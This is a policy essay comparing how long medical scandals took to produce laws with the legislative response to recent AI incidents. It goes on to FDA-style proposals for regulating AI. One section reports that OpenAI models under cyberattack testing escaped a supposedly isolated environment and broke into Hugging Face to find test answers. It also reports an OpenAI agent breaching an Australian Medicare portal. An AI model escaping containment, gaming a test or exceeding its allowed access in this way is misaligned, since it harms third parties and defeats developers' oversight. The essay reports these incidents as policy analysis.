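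Fraser and colleagues' conclusion is broader than it sounds, because the "external pressures" it covers include the manufacturers' campaign for a single market. It is hard to think of a law that nobody pressed for. They contrast reactive laws with rules planned from first principles, which are probably rare in any field.

The long gaps between harms and rules in their own summary are a further reason for doubt. It pairs X-ray injuries from 1898 onwards with European recommendations of 1975, and a poisoning from cooking oil in the 1980s with a food law of 2002. If a harm can count as a possible cause of a law made 77 years later, almost every law will have a possible cause. They also list more than 30 national measures on drugs and devices from 1927 to 1991, mostly without naming any scandal. The Dutch device act of 1970, for example, came seven years after the country's Health Council advised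 regulating metal implants. Scandals that the list leaves out may have prompted some of these measures.

The evidence better supports the narrower claim that harm came before several of the first laws requiring companies to prove their products were safe, and that in 1938 it clearly changed what the law said. Even tighter regulation did not always require a scandal, as with the EU's 2007 amendment and West Germany's 1961 drug law. Scandals probably do make a law more likely, but we cannot tell from the medical cases by how much. To find out, a researcher would have to start with a list of harms, such as every serious recall in one decade, and then check which ones led to a law.

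## How long the delays were

When a scandal led to a law, researchers can measure the delay between the two. The table covers five scandals and the law usually credited to each.

| Case | First harm | Disclosure | Law adopted | Duties first bind | Detection lag | Enactment lag | Application lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide | September 1937 | 11 October 1937 | 25 June 1938 | 25 June 1938 | About 1 month | 8 months | None |
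| Thalidomide (US law) | About 1957, in Europe | 20 November 1961 | 10 October 1962 | February 1963 | About 4 years | 11 months | 4 months |
| Dalkon Shield | 1971 or soon after | 28 June 1974 | 28 May 1976 | 28 May 1976 | Up to 3½ years | 23 months | None |
| Therac-25 | 3 June 1985 | 2 May 1986 | 28 November 1990 | 28 November 1991 | 11 months | 55 months | 12 months |
| PIP | About 2001 | End of March 2010 | 5 April 2017 | 26 May 2021 | About 9 years | 84 months | 50 months |

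The dates of the laws are certain, and most of the doubt is about when the first harms occurred. The manufacturer began shipping the elixir on 4 September 1937, according to EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal*, so the detection lag cannot have been much more than five weeks. Nobody knows which woman the Dalkon Shield injured first, or which implant was the first to rupture because of PIP's cheap gel, so those two detection lags start from the Shield's first national sales and PIP's change of gel. In three of the five cases, the harm went undetected for longer than legislators then took to act.

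The application lags look short because they end when the first important duties took effect for companies or hospitals. Other duties took much longer. U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) postponed the efficacy rule for drugs that already had approval, and the FDA did not seriously begin reviewing those drugs until 1966. American regulators did not finish classifying devices until about 1988, and high-risk devices already on sale in Europe have until the end of 2027 to meet the 2017 law. The median application lag is four months using the dates in the table, but about four years using these later dates.

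### How far the median moves

The median enactment lag is 23 months and the mean is 36. Lags range from eight to 84 months, so neither figure describes a typical case very well. Both also depend on choices that reasonable people could make differently.

| How the lag is counted | Shortest | Median | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 8 months | 23 months | 84 months |
| Thalidomide from the *Washington Post* story, PIP from December 2011 | 3 months | 23 months | 63 months |
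| Dalkon Shield from the Senate hearing of January 1975 | 8 months | 16 months | 84 months |
| Without the Therac-25 | 8 months | 17 months | 84 months |
| All three later starting dates, without the Therac-25 | 3 months | 12 months | 63 months |
| From first harm instead of disclosure | About 10 months | About 65 months | About 16 years |

The later dates for thalidomide and PIP mark when politicians came under pressure, months or years after doctors and officials had learned the main facts. Using these dates changes the shortest and longest lags but not the median, because the Dalkon Shield is still the middle case. However, the median is that one device's lag, so it drops by seven months if the device's own starting date changes.

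There is a good case for leaving out the Therac-25, because audits and a faulty heart valve did more than the radiation accidents to bring about the 1990 act. President Bush signed the act nine months after the House hearing on the valve, so the law can look slow or fast depending on which scandal is treated as its cause. But nine months understates the delay for the valve, which the manufacturer had withdrawn in 1986.

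The best short summary of the delay is probably "about one to two years, with some cases far longer". The last row matters more for patients, because it shows that half of these laws came more than five years after the product first hurt someone.

### Were pending bills faster?

Legislators had made very different amounts of progress when these scandals broke. The Senate had passed the food and drug bill in March 1937 and a device bill in February 1974. Kefauver had introduced his drug bill and held long hearings, but neither chamber had passed it. When the FDA declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986, federal auditors had only recently finished the fieldwork for their first report on device injuries. By March 2010 the European Commission had consulted the public about a new device law, but it did not publish a proposal for another two and a half years.

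The three cases with a pending bill took eight, 11 and 23 months, and the other two took 55 and 84. Kingdon's theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weak, because those three cases would be the three fastest one time in ten even if pending bills made no difference.

Other explanations also fit these five delays. Both drug laws came faster than all three device laws. Each delay was also longer than the one before it, from 1937 to 2010, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. Perhaps legislatures became slower, or the laws became longer and harder to agree on. The slowest case is also the only European one, and it needed a deal between the European Parliament and a council of 28 governments. Five cases are too few to separate these explanations from the effect of a pending bill. It is also debatable whether Kefauver's bill counts as ready, because it was in trouble before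 the scandal. If it doesn't, the delays in the two groups overlap.

Judging by the history of individual bills, drafting time does not seem to be the main thing a pending bill saves. According to the Institute of Medicine, Peter Hutt and three others took two months to rewrite the American device bill completely. O'Reilly describes four days of House hearings in July 1975 and eight subcommittee sessions on the text before the bill left committee in January 1976. This was a small amount of work for a 23-month lag, most of which was spent waiting for the House to take up the subject.

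According to Cavers, the Senate did not pass its separate bill on new drugs until 5 May 1938. The idea still became law seven weeks later because the House could attach it to a larger bill that was already pending.

The PIP reform would probably have been slow even if a bill had already been pending. The Commission published its proposal in September 2012, and adoption took another four and a half years. If the proposal had been ready on the day French inspectors found the gel, and negotiations had taken just as long, the delay would still have been more than twice as long as the Dalkon Shield's.

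It is also unclear how much Kefauver's preparation contributed in 1962. In Ballentine's account, a disaster pushed through a pending bill, as one had in 1938. But Time's *Medicine* (1962) reported that national shock, not Kefauver's three-year investigation, had got the law passed. Both chambers passed it unanimously, and with that much support, Congress might have passed a hastily written bill almost as quickly.

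The best evidence that a pending bill speeds up reform comes from comparing responses to the same scandal. The American law on thalidomide came years before the British and West German ones. After the Cumberlege review, British ministers created a patient safety commissioner within months but have still not decided on payments. In both comparisons, the faster response had a bill already pending, though differences between the countries could also explain the first gap, and differences in cost the second. Together with the five lags, these comparisons make it likely that a pending bill shortens the delay, but they do not show by how many months.

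### The longer gaps in Fraser and colleagues' table

Fraser and colleagues also pair harms with laws, and the gaps they find are much longer. Their table gives these gaps in years or decades, not days. It covers only the first American or European law in each field and therefore omits the 1962 drug law, the 1990 device law and the 2017 regulation. It pairs thalidomide with the European directive of 1965, so only sulfanilamide and the Dalkon Shield have the same law in both tables.

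| Harm, as Fraser and colleagues date it | First law | Gap from the earliest possible year |
|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide, 1937 | US drug law, 1938 | 1 year |
| Devices including the Dalkon Shield, 1970s | US device law, 1976 | 6 years |
| Thalidomide, 1957 to 1962 | European drug directive, 1965 | 8 years |
| Björk-Shiley heart valves, from 1978 | European device directive, 1993 | 15 years |
| Pacemaker faults, 1970s | European implant directive, 1990 | 20 years |
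| Toxic cooking oil, 1980s | European food law, 2002 | 22 years |
| X-ray injuries, from 1898 | European recommendations, 1975 | 77 years |

The median gap here is 15 years, compared with about five and a half for the five cases when they are also measured from the first harm. The two figures are compatible because Fraser and colleagues' European rows include the time a new institution took to acquire a role in health as well as the time it took to respond. A 1957 treaty created the European Economic Community, so 59 of the 77 years for X-rays passed before it could have acted. The table leaves out the rules that national governments had in the meantime.

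Dating by year is also too coarse for fast cases, because a gap of "one year" can mean anything from a few days to almost two years. Fraser and colleagues did not set out to measure delays, and they warn that some of the pairs may be coincidental, so their table is better used as a list of candidate pairs than as a measure of delays.

### Scandals that have no law yet

Both tables leave out scandals that have not produced a law. Statisticians call these cases censored, meaning that we know only the minimum lag, which is the time that has passed so far. Leaving them out makes legislatures look faster than they are, because slow responses are the most likely to be unfinished when someone measures the lags.

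Adding Essure, a contraceptive coil, to the five cases raises the median lag from 23 months to 39. Its critics had a bill before Congress by November 2015, so the harm was public by then. Congress has still passed no law in response, which makes the lag at least 133 months. A second unfinished case that had already lasted longer than 55 months would raise the median to 55, whatever happened to either case later. With six such cases, fewer than half of the scandals would have led to a law, and the median would be unknown.

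Some of these scandals will never lead to a law, and Essure may be one of them now that Bayer has stopped selling it. A researcher therefore has to estimate both the share of scandals that lead to a law and the delay among those that do. The average delay can be short even if very few scandals lead to a law.

The usual remedy is to count each scandal for as long as someone has followed it. Suppose that ten scandals break and two lead to a law within a year. Three of the other eight are so recent that only one year has passed. Researchers have followed the remaining five for a second year, and one of those leads to a law in that year. The estimated chance of having no law after two years is 8/10 × 4/5, or 64%, so an estimated 36% of scandals lead to a law within two years. Dividing three laws by ten scandals gives 30%, because it counts the three recent scandals as if they had already gone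 a second year without a law. Averaging the three known delays gives a figure below two years and ignores the other seven scandals. The first method assumes that recent scandals will turn out like older ones, which may be wrong if politics has changed.

Nobody seems to have done this for medical scandals.

### Larger samples from finance and natural disasters

Finance has the longest records. Banner (1997), in *What Causes New Securities Regulation?*, drew on 300 years of evidence and answered "crashes". Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2018), in *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, tested a similar idea and also counted the years in which nothing happened. They searched leading newspapers in 26 countries for frauds and other corporate scandals, back to 1800 where possible, and collected rules on accounting and investor protection. They found 2,244 scandals and 1,081 regulations up to 2015. They dated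 each scandal by its first press coverage and each rule by its enactment. These dates are close to the two that define the enactment lag here.

Hail and colleagues then estimated whether a country was more likely to adopt a rule after scandals in the previous three years, allowing for its earlier rules, income and inflation. A scandal in each of those years raised the probability of a new rule by only about six percentage points, compared with three years without one. Countries adopted at least one rule in 21% of the years in the sample.

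The effect was clear only between the Second World War and about 1970. Hail and colleagues suggest that scandals then became too common for the test to work well, since Britain had only six years without one between 1970 and 2015. They did not match each scandal to a law, so they give no average delay. But the link was just as strong, and sometimes stronger, when they measured scandals three years before the rule instead of one year before. That fits a typical delay of years better than one of months.

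*Patterns of Lawmaking* (2017), a dissertation on Congress, comes closer to measuring speed. It covers 11,584 American laws passed over more than four decades and finds that Congress passes laws faster during crises and that these laws are longer. It attributes the extra length to legislators adding their own proposals to a bill that is sure to pass. Romano made a similar complaint about Sarbanes-Oxley. The sample has the same weakness as the five medical cases, because it contains only laws that passed. Crises may speed up successful bills without changing how many succeed.

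Research on natural disasters avoids that problem by starting from countries' exposure to harm. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries by the number of floods, storms and similar events each had from 2007 to 2011, and by the deaths, economic losses and people affected. It then examined whether each country's policies for reducing disaster risk had improved by 2011 to 2015, using scores from one to five that governments gave themselves on 22 activities. Countries with more frequent or more severe disasters than usual did not improve more than the others and, if anything, improved slightly less.

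This is the strongest evidence against assuming that harm leads to reform, but it has limits. Governments may score themselves generously, and the scores measure policies in general, not laws. The study also covers only eight years, so it would miss many responses as slow as the one to PIP. Finally, a flood has no manufacturer for voters to blame, and such blame may be part of what makes a medical scandal politically powerful.

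## What AI incidents have led to since 2024

The same three lags can describe AI incidents, although most are so recent that the lags have not yet ended. Since 2024, faked sexual images and the deaths of young chatbot users have led to new laws. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked another company. Many experts called this a warning shot, meaning an incident short of catastrophe that makes a larger danger credible. By early December, the attack had led to several bills and a lawsuit, but no new law.

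### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and data, according to Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on general release that month, and the other was a more capable research prototype. To see their full abilities, OpenAI had turned off some of their usual safeguards and put them in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

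The known harm was small, and nobody reported an injury. The models accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or software (Virtualization & Cloud Review, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) later said that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services.

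Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but did not know whose system it was. OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July. The detection lag was ten days, or five if Hugging Face's announcement counts as the disclosure. That is shorter than the lag in any of the medical scandals, partly because the victim was a technology company that monitored its computers closely. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July, several days after Hugging Face had stopped the attack.

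OpenAI also chose to publish what it knew. Covino and colleagues point out that no federal rule requires a company to report incidents with models it uses internally. Other incidents may therefore take much longer to detect, or never become public.

### Bills that were ready beforehand

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Democratic Representative Ted Lieu and Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require the largest developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown in an emergency, and a company that defied the order could face a penalty of $20 million a day. Possible triggers include at least ten deaths, $100 million in economic damage, or a model that tries to evade shutdown, according to *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol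 Hill Action* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

The attack gave the sponsors an argument for the bill, but they probably already had the idea. Their posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before anyone outside the two companies could have read about the attack.

The audit bill, known as the FRONTIER Act, also came from an older, longer draft. That draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), was dated 2 June and already had a part on independent verification. The bill's main sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, spent seven weeks revising it in response to comments, according to Capitol Releases. Six House members from both parties introduced the bill on 23 July. It would require the largest developers to publish their safety plans, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department.

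Before OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner had also proposed that the National Security Agency test the most powerful models prior to release. He said afterwards that the incident was "precisely why" such testing was needed (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). This sequence fits Kingdon's account of how a policy window works.

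Some of these solutions fit the problem better than others. Testing before release would not have been enough to cover the research prototype, because OpenAI never meant to release it. The Kill Switch Act fits even less well. It covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The July attack began in such a test. Even without that exclusion, the bill would have done little, because OpenAI did not know that anything needed switching off until the attack was over. The sponsors nevertheless said in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) that their bill "addresses the problems" caused by the incident.

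The FRONTIER Act comes closer, because its sponsors want it to govern model development as well as deployment. An auditor might have asked how OpenAI isolated its tests and who monitored them.

The attack itself seems to have had more influence on the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 3 September. The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to write standards for organisations that use AI agents (systems that act on their own). An organisation would keep a list of its agents and a tamper-proof log of what they do. The standards would be voluntary for most companies, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*.

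| Bill | Introduced | Older than the disclosure? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Yes, draft of 13 July | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | Yes, draft of 2 June | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | 3 September | Apparently not | Introduced but not passed |
| AI Emergency Button Act | September | Not known | Blocked by the Senate in September |

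### Congress in late 2026

Members of Congress showed plenty of interest but did not agree on a bill. In mid-September, after industry figures had warned publicly about the dangers of frontier AI, President Trump called the issue a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but doubted it would gain much support. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported these positions and found no bill with enough support to pass. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the November elections as "essentially shut".

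The same month, the Senate blocked the AI Emergency Button Act, a Republican senator's bill that would have required developers to build their systems so that people could shut them down. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a plan to address catastrophic risks. The same day, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

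Democrats then won both chambers. Trump had said before the vote that he would become "Mr. Veto" if that happened, but *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) points out that AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties sometimes agree. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, wants his bill passed before the old Congress ends. Any bill that has not become law by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

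Much of the remaining disagreement is about who should regulate. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new requirements for audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Lieu rejects any federal law that limits how strict state rules can be. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones, but Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that the text had not appeared. A similar dispute, over who should police advertising, delayed the American drug bill of the 1930s.

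By early December, three House members were starting an AI safety caucus to help Congress move faster, and the main bills were still in committee, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*.

It is too early to call this a failure. Four and a half months have passed since the disclosure, and the fastest of the five medical laws took eight months.

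### Officials with existing powers

Officials who did not need a new law acted sooner, as the FDA had with the Therac-25. On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing. In their letter (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026), they expressed concern that the company had apparently failed to notice the attack while it was happening.

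California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began an investigation after the attack and sued OpenAI on 16 November. He is suing under state laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices, and wants a judge to make the company change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he objects to. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and answered subpoenas largely with material it had already published (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). A company spokesman replied that every major AI laboratory faces the same challenge and that OpenAI had been open about its efforts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

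The federal government's strongest action came before the attack, prompted by a demonstration of what a model could do. In April, Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, revealed a model called Mythos that was strikingly good at finding security flaws. In early June, Trump ordered officials to set up a process for evaluating such models and invited companies to give the government 30 days' access before release. Later that week, after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on a related model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to take both models offline. It lifted the restrictions two weeks later. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) describes these events as a marked shift by an administration that had come into office promising to leave the industry alone.

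Lieu argues that the June episode shows why Congress should act, because officials had to improvise with a trade law that set no thresholds and gave them no option short of a shutdown. But the episode also weakens the case for urgency, since the government evidently can stop a model when it wants to.

### The dispute over what the attack showed

Klonick (2026), a law professor, argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that hype about the incident is steering regulators to the wrong fixes. Klonick describes three reactions to the incident. Some people, including Hugging Face's chief executive, were mainly impressed. Others, such as the campaign group ControlAI, were both impressed and frightened, and renewed their call for an international ban on superintelligent AI. Many security specialists blamed OpenAI, and one called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

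Klonick mostly agrees with the specialists. She thinks OpenAI described its models as irresistibly capable because that account is flattering, especially to a company preparing to sell shares to the public. She argues that legislators who accept it will favor a kill switch, a remedy for an overly powerful machine, and neglect the ordinary problem of a firm that disabled its safeguards, built a poor enclosure and exposed another company to harm without outside oversight. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, audits of testing practices, security standards for internal tests, and clear liability for harm to third parties. She also warns that bad rules, such as those behind website cookie notices, are hard to replace once companies have adapted to them.

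Her criticism of the kill switch is persuasive, especially because the bill excludes structured testing. She is less fair to Congress, because the FRONTIER Act, introduced six days before her article came out, contains two of the measures she wants, audits and incident reports. She also goes too far when she says that the models got out because "someone left the door open". OpenAI's later account suggests the escape took considerable skill. The models' capability and careless containment could both have contributed, and a company with more capable models needs better containment.

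Supporters of stronger rules emphasise that nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face. Covino and colleagues call the attack the first known case in which an AI system chose a target against its developer's intentions and carried out the whole attack by itself. But Bill Gates said talk of kill switches showed how little some people understood the technology, since models could not yet take over computers and resist being shut down. He favours mandatory monitoring.

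The attack also gave people a reason to want fewer restrictions. American models refused to help Hugging Face analyse it because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender's questions from an attacker's, so the company used a Chinese model instead. Its chief executive concluded that defenders need open models without such safeguards, but Kahn and Forlini quote an Oxford researcher who expects governments to restrict open models further.

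Some experts had told Kahn and Forlini that it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to make governments act. Three Mile Island may be the wrong model, because its results were less concrete than those of the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The harm from the July attack was hard to see and politicians were already divided, as was the case after Three Mile Island in 1979.

### Fake images, chatbots and a Medicare portal

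Other AI harms have been easier for legislators to act on.

| Harm | Disclosure | Law | Enactment lag | Application lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faked sexual images, United States | January 2024 | Take It Down Act, 19 May 2025 | 16 months | 12 months, for platforms |
| Deaths of young chatbot users | October 2024 | California's SB 243, 13 October 2025 | 12 months | Under 3 months |
| Sexualised images made with Grok | Early January 2026 | EU amending law, in force 27 July 2026 | Almost 7 months | 4 months |
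| Attack on Hugging Face | 21 July 2026 | None | 4½ months so far | None yet |
| Breach of an Australian Medicare portal | September 2026, to the government | None known | Under 3 months so far | None yet |

In January 2024, faked sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across the social network X. American teenagers had already complained that classmates were making such images of them. The Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to publish these images and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a complaint. The Senate first passed the bill in December 2024. It lapsed when that Congress ended, and the next Congress passed it within four months. The AI bills now in committee could also pass in a later Congress if they lapse, although hardly anyone in Congress opposed the Take It Down Act.

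In the last days of 2025, users of X started asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs. Six weeks earlier, the European Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, an amendment meant to make the EU's AI Act easier for companies to comply with. During the negotiations, legislators added a ban on AI "nudification" apps and on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The amendment also postponed the act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in the National Law Review.

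This resembles the late addition of drug safety to the American act of 1938. The EU also had a deadline, because many of the high-risk duties would have taken effect on 2 August 2026 without the amendment. The ban passed quickly largely because it was part of a law that governments and companies wanted finished by then for other reasons. The lag looks much longer if it is measured from September 2023, when fake nude pictures of schoolgirls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo made international news.

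In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son that February. Three months later, California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243. In August 2025, while the bill was pending, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had also died by suicide sued OpenAI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October 2025. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide, tell users that they are talking to a machine when this might not be obvious, and remind children to take breaks. Users can sue if a violation injures them. New York had adopted a shorter law on companion chatbots in May 2025.

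SB 243 fits the tragedy account well because its main duties address the failures the parents described. The law does not depend on proof that the chatbots caused the deaths, which OpenAI disputes in its case. The outcry was enough to bring in warnings and procedures, but on the same day Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children altogether.

The Australian case is closer to the attack on Hugging Face. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system, and the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In November the government was still planning its response. It could return to the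 ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI that it consulted on in 2024 and dropped in December 2025.

The incidents that led to laws had identifiable victims, many of them children, and a remedy that legislators could describe in a sentence. The two attacks by OpenAI's models had neither, but they are also much more recent, so the comparison may change in a year or two.

### Laws that came before a disaster

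The most important laws on frontier AI did not follow an AI disaster. The EU's AI Act goes back to July 2019, when Ursula von der Leyen, then a candidate for president of the European Commission, promised to propose legislation on AI. In January 2021, the Dutch government resigned after its tax authority, which used a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The scandal gave supporters of the already promised law a strong example. The Commission published its proposal in April 2021, aiming to protect people's safety and rights and to prevent each country from writing its own rules, much as it had with medical devices in the 1980s.

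The original proposal for the EU's AI Act had almost no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The impression ChatGPT made on people influenced the law more than any harm from AI did. The EU adopted the act in 2024.

California's SB 53 followed a stricter bill on frontier models, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. He asked a group of experts for advice, they reported in June 2025, and he signed SB 53 that September. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours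 to report an incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in The Paypers.

Illinois went further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster dates the signing to July 2026 in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The legislature's regular session ends in May, so lawmakers had almost certainly voted before the attack on Hugging Face became known. The examples of California and New York, and the lack of a federal law, are more likely to explain why they passed the bill.

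Warnings about future harm, earlier bills and competition between governments seem to explain these laws better than any scandal does. The laws are also hard to reconcile with the simplest form of Stigler's theory, because the state laws place their heaviest duties on the largest companies.

Legislators who write a law before a disaster have to guess what the disaster will look like. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, but Covino and colleagues think the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in SB 53 and in the New York and Illinois laws. They add that even a company that has to report need send little more than a summary.

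## Where the comparison between medicine and AI holds and fails

People who want stricter AI laws often ask for an agency like the FDA. Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon did so on 16 September 2026, after experts at a briefing had recommended one. "You need the equivalent of FDA controlling new drugs," he said (Merison, 2026, *Sen. Jeff Merkley calls for FDA-style federal oversight of AI safety*). Andrew Tutt had already published "An FDA for Algorithms" in a law journal in 2017, and later writers have worked out in detail what such an agency could and could not copy from medicine.

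### What the proposals would copy

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on interviews with 20 experts. It is about foundation models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. It argues that these models are at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk devices and may be just as dangerous. It would copy five features of the FDA's system:

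- scrutiny that increases with a product's risk and novelty
- contact between regulator and developer from an early stage
- wide access to the company's information
- a burden of proof on the developer
- a balance between safety and access to new products

The Ada Lovelace Institute also describes the system's weaknesses. Compliance is expensive, which favours large companies. The FDA judges a product for a particular use, which a foundation model doesn't have. The agency depends on industry for expertise, and about a quarter of its advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over a five-year period.

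Medicine and AI also differ in where danger begins. Regulators know that the danger from a medical device begins roughly when it reaches consumers, and the FDA can step in before then. The danger from a foundation model may come from the training data, the training itself, the release or another company's product. It can also arise in an internal test, as it did in July 2026.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes to deal with this problem by requiring permission earlier. It opens with the elixir of 1937 and suggests that AI may be in the quiet period before a similar disaster. Its proposal borrows more from aircraft certification than from drug trials. A company planning to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power would need a licence before starting. During training, the company and the regulator would agree on safety requirements and an experiment to test each one. The company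 would then run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results and set conditions for the model's use. The early licence is partly meant to prevent theft, because a thief could copy a trained model before anyone had approved its release.

*Certified Safe* admits that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements for showing that a model is safe, or reliable experiments to test them all. A company could also secretly use an unapproved model for its own work. The proposal draws on *An FDA for AI?*, a 2024 paper by Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who co-wrote the study of the 1938 act. According to *Certified Safe*, they argue that companies would test more if a regulator's standard for release were higher than their own. But Ezell and Carpenter also warn that there could be too many companies to supervise, and that AI's unfamiliar risks make it hard to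 specify what a developer must prove.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, would copy for AI the requirement to prove that a product works and the FDA's power to make companies produce and disclose evidence. It points out that a drug trial has an agreed end point, such as lower blood pressure, while the maker of a general-purpose model seldom makes a claim specific enough to test. Doctors and insurers also provide a second check on medicines, which has few equivalents in AI.

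Doctors have long used drugs without knowing exactly why they help, so the common objection that developers cannot fully explain how their models work does little to weaken the comparison. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) makes this point but identifies a different difficulty, which is that a drug has a stable composition, while an AI system changes over time and behaves differently in different settings.

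One legal objection to an approval scheme applies only in the United States, where developers might claim that the First Amendment protects a model's output as speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that the scheme would give developers enough procedural protection even if courts accepted that claim.

### Which differences would change the delay?

These proposals concern what a law should require. Other differences between medicine and AI affect how long it would take to pass one.

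Thalidomide's victims were visible, so reporters could photograph the injured children and officials could count them. Some AI harms are also visible. Faked sexual images and the deaths of young chatbot users led to laws within 16 months. But a frontier model's failure may injure nobody, as in July 2026, or harm millions of people slightly. The AI Now Institute adds that employers, banks and police often use AI on people who do not know about it and so cannot complain. This should lengthen both the detection lag and the enactment lag, unless a failure visibly kills people.

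**Attribution to one product.** Widukind Lenz could ask mothers whether they had taken thalidomide. A crime committed with help from an AI model is harder to attribute, because the developer, the company that built an application on the model and the criminal all contributed. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that causation is difficult to prove even in medicine, where a doctor supervises a single-purpose program, and that it would be much harder to prove with frontier AI. Doubt about the cause delays detection and gives a company room to deny responsibility, as the maker of the Therac-25 did. Attribution is easier in other ways, because few companies make frontier models and computers keep records. OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers within days, though outsiders depended on the company to disclose it.

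**A product that changes.** Drug regulators review a medicine again if its formulation changes significantly. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) suggests a similar review for major modifications to AI models, if models ever need approval. The regulator would have to decide which changes were major, and companies other than the original developer might also be making them, which should lengthen the application lag. Updates may also lengthen the enactment lag, because a developer can say it has already fixed the version that caused a scandal. A fix is sometimes a good reason not to legislate. But according to *Will there be warning shots?*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book against building superintelligent AI, developers usually retrain a model until bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it.

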